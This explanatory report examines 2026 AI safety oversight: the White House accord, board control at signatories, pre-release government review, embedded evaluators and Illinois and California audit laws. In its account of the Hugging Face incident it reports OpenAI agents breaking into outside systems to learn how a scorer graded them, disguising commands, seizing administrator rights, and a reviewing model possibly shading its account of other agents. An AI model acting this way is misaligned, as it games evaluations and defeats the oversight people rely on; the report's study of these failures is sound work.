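1. **Controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
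2. **An internal team.** Employees check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outside body assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors oversees this work, receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

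The companies also agreed to meet to develop standards and accepted that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time."

Trump called the accord "morally binding." As the National Law Review points out, it has no legal force, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. It does not define an independent auditor, set testing methods or require anyone to publish an audit. The committee's duty to see problems fixed implies it can give management some instructions, but the accord does not mention a power to hold back a release.

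The standard of review is also weak. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended," but the company decides what each control is intended to do. A filter designed to stop 60 percent of dangerous requests passes if it stops 60 percent. The accord does not require the auditor to judge whether 60 percent is enough.

American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a signatory could still face legal action over its promises, for example if it advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned. That gives companies a reason to be truthful about what they have done, but also a reason to be vague.

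### The internal team

The internal team resembles an internal audit department, which most large companies have for their accounts. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that such a department could find ineffective risk management practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. He thought an internal audit department might not be enough but was an obvious first step.

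The reporting line matters most when managers dislike what the auditors find. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, head of internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom, was investigating strange accounting entries when the chief financial officer asked her to postpone the work. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and WorldCom soon disclosed that it had misstated $3.8 billion of expenses. If she could have reported only to the chief financial officer, the fraud would probably have lasted longer.

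The accord's committee receives reports from internal auditors, so the team seems to have a similar route to the board. But the accord does not stop management from appointing the team's head, setting its budget or dismissing its members. It also makes the team responsible for getting problems fixed. Internal auditors usually avoid fixing problems themselves, because they would later have to judge their own work.

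An internal auditor gives assurance about a process. OpenAI's monitors, for example, were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. An auditor could look for such gaps by picking evaluations at random from a list and checking whether the monitors were on. If they were off in 5 percent of evaluations, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one unmonitored evaluation. If they were off in only 1 percent, the chance would fall to about 45 percent. Auditors can improve the odds by concentrating on the most dangerous evaluations, but they need a complete list, and it will normally come from the staff they are checking.

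This kind of audit would provide little evidence of whether a working monitor can recognise a new form of attack. Assessing that takes research skill, and the people who have it mostly work for the teams under review.

Management can also put pressure on internal auditors. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). More than half said they had been told at least once to leave out or change an important finding. Most were experienced people in a profession with written standards and decades of practice, which a new safety team at an AI developer would lack.

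Two disputes at the signatories show why protection from managers matters. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former engineer has sued xAI, alleging that it fired him illegally after he raised safety concerns. Basu recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI had staff who could see a problem but needed a way to bypass the executives.

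### What developers had promised before

The best survey of developers' earlier commitments is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Simeon Campos and Henry Papadatos. They scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance, which includes internal audit, external audit and board oversight.

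Total scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so developers could have improved a great deal by borrowing from one another. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a company would score badly if its framework never mentioned its excellent committee, and well if it described a committee in detail and then ignored it.

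The study also found that almost none of the companies had set a numerical risk tolerance or specified which capabilities would make them pause development. A company could carry out all four layers of the accord without doing either.

### Auditors the companies choose

Avani Desai, chief executive of the security assessment firm Schellman, thinks the accord's main weakness is its lack of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it now assesses. Another might agree a scope so narrow that the report leaves out the worst risks, and customers might then take a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

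She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria, and submit their own work to independent review. The accord gives nobody the job of reviewing assessors' work. Schellman sells the kind of accredited assessment she recommends, so stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it business. Her examples are still convincing because they depend on ordinary incentives that anyone can check, such as an assessor's reason to soften a finding in order to be hired again the next year.

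The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company hire just one, but Desai thinks the work needs the skills of both an auditor and a technical evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so the six reports may be impossible to compare, even if the companies choose to publish them.

The accord's defenders do not claim it is complete. Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to," according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), and Dario Amodei also told reporters it was a start. Its speed is an advantage. If Gold's source is right, the industry went from an idea to a signed commitment in about a week, faster than Congress could have passed a law.

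The National Law Review argues more persuasively that the design is familiar. Banks and listed companies already combine management controls, internal testing, outside testing and board oversight, so directors and auditors know roughly what to do. A duty to have effective controls and test them may also last longer than a rule specifying how to build a model, because the technology changes fast. Congress could later add penalties and standards for auditors without changing the basic structure.

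David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu reads this as treating the job as done. If Congress also treats the accord as sufficient rather than as a start, it may delay the law that would make the accord enforceable.

### Who can replace the committee

Directors normally appoint and can replace the members of a board committee, and stockholders elect the directors. The committee is therefore the final reviewer only if nobody above it can overturn its decisions by changing its members. The six signatories differ greatly on this point.

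| Signatory | Who can replace most of the directors | Votes behind that power |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | About 61% |
| xAI, through SpaceX | Elon Musk, chief executive | About 79% before SpaceX listed its shares |
| Google, through Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Slightly more than half |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Special shares |
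| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, subject to the founders' powers | Special share |
| Nvidia | Stockholders generally | No holder has a majority |

The figures for Meta and Alphabet come from the companies' 2025 filings, and Musk's comes from a filing SpaceX made with the Federal Communications Commission before it listed, so the current percentages may differ slightly. All three companies have shares with extra votes, which lets Zuckerberg control Meta with about 13 percent of its stock.

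At Meta, the chain of review ends with Zuckerberg, the person whose decisions the committee would be reviewing. If the committee told him to hold back a model and he disagreed, he could try to persuade the directors and, if that failed, vote them out at the next annual meeting, or sooner if Meta's rules allow. In 2019, a proposal to replace him as chair with an independent director failed even though, by press estimates, about two-thirds of the votes cast by outside investors supported it.

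Controlling stockholders do use this power. In June 2016 National Amusements, the Redstone family's company, removed five of the eleven directors of the media group Viacom, including its chief executive and its lead independent director. The directors went to court, and the two sides settled in August. The dispute was about business rather than safety, but it suggests that directors who resist may gain a couple of months, which is enough to delay a model and perhaps to persuade others that it is dangerous.

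Musk's position at SpaceX is even stronger, and his company also has few independent directors to choose from. It regarded six as independent until November, when Donald Harrison resigned, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX director resigns from board one day after US elections*. Harrison is an executive at Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is SpaceX's second-largest stockholder and a competitor in AI. He may well have been independent of Musk, but he would have been an awkward choice for a committee that reads confidential reports on Grok's weaknesses.

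Of the five who remain, Luke Nosek and Roelof Botha worked with Musk at PayPal, and Ira Ehrenpreis is also a director of Tesla, Musk's car company. These ties don't prove that they would be lenient, but stock exchange rules on independence mainly cover jobs and payments, and a director can pass them after twenty years of friendship with the chief executive. SpaceX has also asked a committee of independent directors to consider a merger with Tesla, so some of the same people may have to learn about AI safety while negotiating one of the largest deals in history.

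The law gives outside stockholders limited help. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Texas as the state of incorporation. Texas lets a listed company bar stockholders from suing on its behalf unless they hold a minimum stake. The company can set that minimum as high as 3 percent, which few investors could afford in SpaceX's case.

At Alphabet, control and management are separate. Sundar Pichai, who signed the accord as Google's chief executive, cannot replace the directors. Page and Brin each have roughly a quarter of the votes and can replace the directors only if they vote together. If they disagree, the other stockholders decide. A committee at Alphabet could therefore overrule Pichai with more confidence than one at Meta could overrule Zuckerberg, at least until the founders get involved. Brin may do so, because he has worked on Google's AI models since 2023.

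Jensen Huang owns less than 4 percent of Nvidia's shares, and no single person could dismiss a committee there for being too strict. The stockholders could do so together, but they are mostly large funds that seldom look at individual product decisions, so the committee's decisions would probably be final in practice. But investors who bought Nvidia for its growth are unlikely to complain that a committee is too lenient.

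Meta already has a board committee that its chief executive cannot so easily control. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled a privacy case against the company, then called Facebook, for $5 billion. The settlement required a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee chooses them, and only a supermajority can remove them. An outside assessor reports to the committee every quarter and must gather evidence rather than rely mainly on management's word. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.

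This is almost the accord's design with the missing parts added. It did not prevent trouble. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the order and said that the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in its privacy programme, which Meta disputed. Still, Meta could not simply replace the assessor, and the findings reached a regulator that could act on them. The signatories could give an AI safety committee the same protection by writing it into their charters, but the accord does not ask them to.

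### Progress by December

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. His administration set up a task force, which had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) summarises the White House's statement:

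- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. It calls the deadlines firm, but the wording "will aim" is weaker than that, and the original accord did not make clear what happens if a company misses a commitment.

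Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to check. This could work if the auditor helps identify what the standards should cover, but that comes close to the conflict Desai describes, in which a firm judges controls it helped design. The White House also described the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety," which is much broader than checking whether controls operate as intended. An auditor negotiating a contract in December would want to know which job it was agreeing to do.

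OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead on paper, mostly because of steps they had taken for other reasons. Each already had a board safety committee and had committed to admitting outside evaluators. Both still had to show that these arrangements covered everything in the accord, since an evaluator who tests models does not necessarily check whether the company's monitors are switched on.

The other four companies, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, accepted the same deadlines, but the White House announced the deadlines for the group and did not say which companies had already appointed a team, an auditor or a committee. The companies needed dates for forming teams and hiring auditors, which suggests that several had not done so nine weeks after signing, though some may have been waiting for common standards. Each committee's first review will also be of its own company's compliance, and nothing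 obliges the committees to publish the results.

### The government's review before release

Separately, the federal government can review the most capable new models before their release if their developers agree, under an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The order restored some of the access the government lost in January 2025, when Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government.

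Cybersecurity is the main concern. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes an order that aims to protect government and private computer systems from attack, prevent the theft of American technology, and reduce burdensome regulation. Anthropic was then limiting access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected partners such as technology companies and banks, according to Fortune (2026).

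By early August the government had reportedly settled the details with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials can test a model for up to 30 days before its public release. The companies reportedly also had a say in the threshold that determines which of their models the review covers. xAI and Nvidia, which later signed the accord, were not among the companies named.

Government testers could add a good deal to the chain of review because they can do things that a company's board committee can't do without help. They can run their own tests instead of reading management's summary, and they may know about threats that no company has heard of. They can also warn the operators of vulnerable systems before a model comes out.

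But the review cannot block a release. If officials found a serious danger on day 29, they could ask the company to wait. It would have strong reasons to listen, because the government is a large customer and can put pressure on it in other ways, but it could still release the model on day 31. Little is public about how the review of Astra went, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked OpenAI for changes or whether OpenAI made any.

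Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, which is easier to do when a review is voluntary. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. In the institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), he called the order an important step but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". The government wants to protect the country from dangerous models, but it also wants American companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and its own agencies may want to use the hacking abilities that make a model dangerous. Even if officials had the power to block releases, they would have to weigh these interests against each other.

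## Outside evaluators placed inside the laboratories

Government testers get a finished model for at most 30 days. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside a developer, could watch the company train the model and check whether it follows its own safety rules. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on every frontier developer to admit a team of such evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the evaluators verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.

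The outside evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and much the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could speak to employees directly and publish their conclusions. The company could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding just because it disliked it.

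In effect, the evaluators would report to the public. Amodei wants this because, although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

None of the powers Amodei lists would let the evaluators stop a release or a training run. He writes that outside evaluators should "confirm" that companies take enough time to make their models safe, which sounds like a condition for going ahead, but he doesn't say in his outline what happens if the evaluators refuse.

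He compares them to the supervisors who work alongside employees inside banks. The comparison is only partly right because the two groups have different powers. American bank supervisors work for regulators that can issue orders and remove executives, but they keep most of their findings confidential. Embedded evaluators could publish their findings but not give orders. Either power can be inadequate without the other. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and its depositors had no way to know about them.

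### From pledges to contracts

Sam Altman soon said that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The terms were harder to agree on. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

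Ten days later, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights to the middle one. Its access is close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but it can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

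OpenAI signed its first four agreements on November 16. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms. With Anthropic's, they give this picture as of early December:

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; publishes without approval |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
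| Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture | Anthropic | Model behaviour and adversarial testing | Early stage; access and publication rights more limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
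| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz likes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The agreements are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first item on Amodei's list. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and points out that the industry has no standard terms yet. In early 2027, it plans to show Transluce how test results inform its release decisions. That would bring an outsider much closer to the company's top-level decisions than assessing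 one training run does.

### Six days at OpenAI

The closest thing to a test of embedded evaluation happened before either pledge. On July 29, eight days after publicly disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who was working under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

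The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, so agents that had done something else of interest might be missing. The investigators pointed this out, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main unapproved message board. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity.

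They established from this evidence that about 1,200 agents had used the board. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how an automated scorer graded the agents' work, and less at stealing the answers. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had disguised.

OpenAI could have published the same figures itself. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew on the investigators' work, and the company had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings. But readers of a company's own report have only the company's word that it looked through all the records. METR could report that the first batch of records was incomplete, that it had asked for more, and how it had tested what it received.

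METR could not question the model most responsible for the attack because OpenAI had shut it down. It could ask OpenAI for data but could not search the company's systems itself. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

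Three people also could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other copies of Sol had used the message board and joined in activity they knew was out of bounds. METR found that Sol sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied. The investigators checked some of Sol's work by hand, but they still relied on a model that might share the fault they were investigating.

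The most important limit was the agreed scope, which let METR learn a great deal about the agents' decisions but gave it no mandate to examine managers' decisions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had argued in July for a full investigation, which might take months, to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and check whether the planned fixes would work. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, all about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test they were taking. The scope excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies, the June advice against stopping the evaluation and the July decision to resume testing.

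OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It allowed METR to print 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR stated that, apart from the gaps it marked, no redaction mattered to its conclusions. It stood by its findings but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls in the drafting and redaction. This shows that a reviewer that depends on invitations can come under pressure even when nobody threatens it.

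### Three dismissals

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained what records existed and how the company had selected them. Their main technical contact was Tomek Korbak. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI complained in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets,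 which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that an investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and was still committed to outside assessors. It signed with METR the following month.

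No public evidence settles who is right. A company can have a good reason to dismiss someone who passes secrets to outsiders, even friendly ones, and privacy limits what it can say about former staff. But the effect on the remaining staff is much the same either way. They know that two people who dealt with outside evaluators lost their jobs, but not what those people did wrong, so they can't tell which conversations are safe. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

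Employees' fear of speaking up hinders an outside reviewer more than an inside one. An evaluator with a badge and a laptop can look things up, but usually someone has to mention that a log exists or that an earlier test had a strange result. Suppose three employees know about a problem and each independently has a 50 percent chance of mentioning it. The evaluator then has an 87.5 percent chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each employee's chance to 10 percent, the evaluator's chance falls to about 27 percent, even though the evaluator can still read the same records.

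The terms under negotiation could affect how openly employees speak to evaluators. Reuters reported that one measure would have the company's staff watch the evaluators at work to prevent leaks. METR had asked for private interviews. Both make sense, but the company can learn what an employee tells an evaluator in front of a colleague.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI takes a middle course by letting Apollo publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms protect OpenAI from gossip, and a published refusal would be quite informative. But they don't protect the employee, whom OpenAI might identify from the request for confirmation. Whistleblower laws are unlikely to help, since they mostly protect reports to officials or managers, not conversations with a private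 nonprofit.

### Who pays the evaluators

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it does accept free access and computing. It reportedly has funding commitments of about $71 million, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. The money allows it to hire, but it remains far smaller than the companies. The free computing it used in six days at OpenAI was worth about 3 percent of its 2024 contributions.

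Anthropic is paying Accenture for Faculty's work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By that standard, Accenture looks like a poor choice. Anthropic sets a looser standard in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which states that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, with revenue of roughly $70 billion a year, could lose Anthropic as a client with little financial effect, but it might still prefer not to displease a partner whose products it helps to sell.

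METR has no fees to lose, but it would lose its subject matter if a company stopped inviting it. Donations may not stay neutral, since AI safety nonprofits are obvious candidates for some of the equity that Anthropic's founders have pledged to charity. An evaluator that took no money from Anthropic could still depend on donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares.

The field is also very small. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano, who now helps oversee safety at OpenAI. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. Evaluators who know the models well enough to be useful will often be former colleagues or possible future employees of the people they assess.

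A reviewer can be paid by the company it reviews and still be independent. American national banks, for example, pay the fees that fund their federal supervisor. Letting a company choose its reviewer does more damage. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which moved it to a different federal supervisor with a reputation for leniency. Within a year it was in such trouble that it had to sell itself. AI developers choose their evaluators directly, and nothing stops them from switching to more lenient ones.

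Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued, in comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each evaluator on METR's team there. That is too few evaluators to check everything, but it may be enough to follow a few grave decisions closely if the evaluators can choose which ones.

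### The public as the last reviewer

If an evaluator can publish its findings but not block a decision, the chain of review ends with the public. Newspaper readers, customers, investors and legislators can react to the findings, but they cannot inspect the evidence. They have to trust the evaluator, which can itself make mistakes.

Two METR reports on Anthropic, both published on November 5, show how much embedded evaluators can achieve. The work behind them began before the embedding agreement, but under similar conditions. For about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its public risk report from August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from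 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published this two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares, when the company had good reason to want to avoid bad publicity. Publishing then is better evidence of METR's independence than any statement of principles, and it counts against the view that a small nonprofit will always be lenient with the companies that give it access.

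Readers could check very little of it, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would worsen the danger by showing other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement.

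His argument about speed is a good one, and evaluators should keep some other things secret too. Publishing an unrepaired security flaw invites attacks, and a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could help someone build one. SecureBio can therefore reasonably be required to get approval before it publishes on that subject. But the same paragraph can be both dangerous to publish and embarrassing to the company, and the company decides what to remove.

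METR responds by being open about the gaps. It had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) had already covered the redactions in the public version, based on METR's reading of an unredacted report. Readers can't see what is missing, but they know roughly how much it matters. Another outsider, bound to secrecy, could also read the disputed passages and rule on them. This would add one more reviewer to the chain, but with a narrow question to answer.

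Publication can serve as a final review only if the evaluator decides what to publish, the company's redactions are narrow and visible, and employees can talk without risking their jobs. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to meeting the first two conditions. The third depends on how a company treats its employees over several years, and no contract with an evaluator can guarantee it.

Even then, somebody has to act on what they read. METR's August report had an effect. Amodei cited it when he called the Hugging Face agents a "fanatically devoted collective" and gave the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Investors are a less reliable audience. Anthropic's shares opened about a third above the offer price two weeks after METR reported how much faster the company was moving. Investors had many reasons to buy, but some probably took the finding as good news.

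Public reaction is also slow. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came out more than six weeks after the attack, and a two-week dispute over a release would be over before an evaluator had finished writing. Giving evaluators a direct line to the board's safety committee would let them warn directors much sooner than they could publish a report, and at both companies the directors can stop a release.

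In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require embedded evaluators. The requirement is one of five elements of the proposed legislation on frontier AI, along with testing and auditing. A legal duty would stop a company from ending an evaluator's access after a harsh report. But the company would keep much of its influence if it could still pick a replacement, so the law would also need to specify who chooses the evaluator.

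## Audits required by state law, and who oversees the auditors

From January 1, 2028, an Illinois law will require each large AI developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check how it handles catastrophic risk, but nobody will oversee the auditors. California and New York also have laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In September 2026 California passed two more laws, under which it will supervise AI auditors. They cover who may audit AI systems and what happens to bad auditors, but they don't require any developer to hire one.

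### The Illinois audit

The audit rule in Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that, in a single incident, a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

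The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the Act requires the developer to publish, but the developer can make the auditor read sensitive documents on site and can restrict note-taking.

The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explains any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends that copy to the state's attorney general and to the emergency management agency that administers the law. Both offices can ask for access to the report. The developer may redact what they see to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify each redaction.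 The Act does not give the auditor a right to say publicly whether the redacted material mattered, although METR can do so under its agreement with Anthropic.

An unfavorable report does not stop a release or a training run. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, and the report would be good evidence, but the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Anthropic takes in $3 million in under half an hour at its recent revenue rate. Having to publish an embarrassing report probably deters a company more than the fine does.

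The Act forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but the listed penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The Act does not let the state license auditors or disqualify careless ones. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI safety has no settled auditing standards yet.

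### California's rules for auditors

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and adds registration-style disclosures and charges to fund the state's oversight, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Both laws rely heavily on what developers report about themselves.

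SB 813, one of California's two new laws, creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organizations (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for approving these organizations and procedures for suspending or removing them. The grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. An approved organization may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses.

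The law does not require anyone to get an audit. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that expects lawsuits might well pay for an audit for this reason, and it would also have a reason to look for a sympathetic auditor.

The other new law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may do the work. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't review systems they helped design or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client on the matter under review. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.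 An audit firm's employees may be the only people who know that a partner softened a finding, and the law protects them if they report misconduct.

The legislature weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version of the bill barred them from doing so for 12 months after an audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only during the audit, so they could start negotiating as soon as it ends.

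| Law | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor examines | Who receives the report | Who can discipline the auditor | Does a bad finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Compliance with the Act, including the developer's own framework | The developer; redacted copies go to the state and the public | Nobody named in the Act | No, but the state can seek a fine |
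| California SB 813 | Whoever wants an audit; the developer may pay | The risks of an AI system | Not specified | Government Operations Agency | No |
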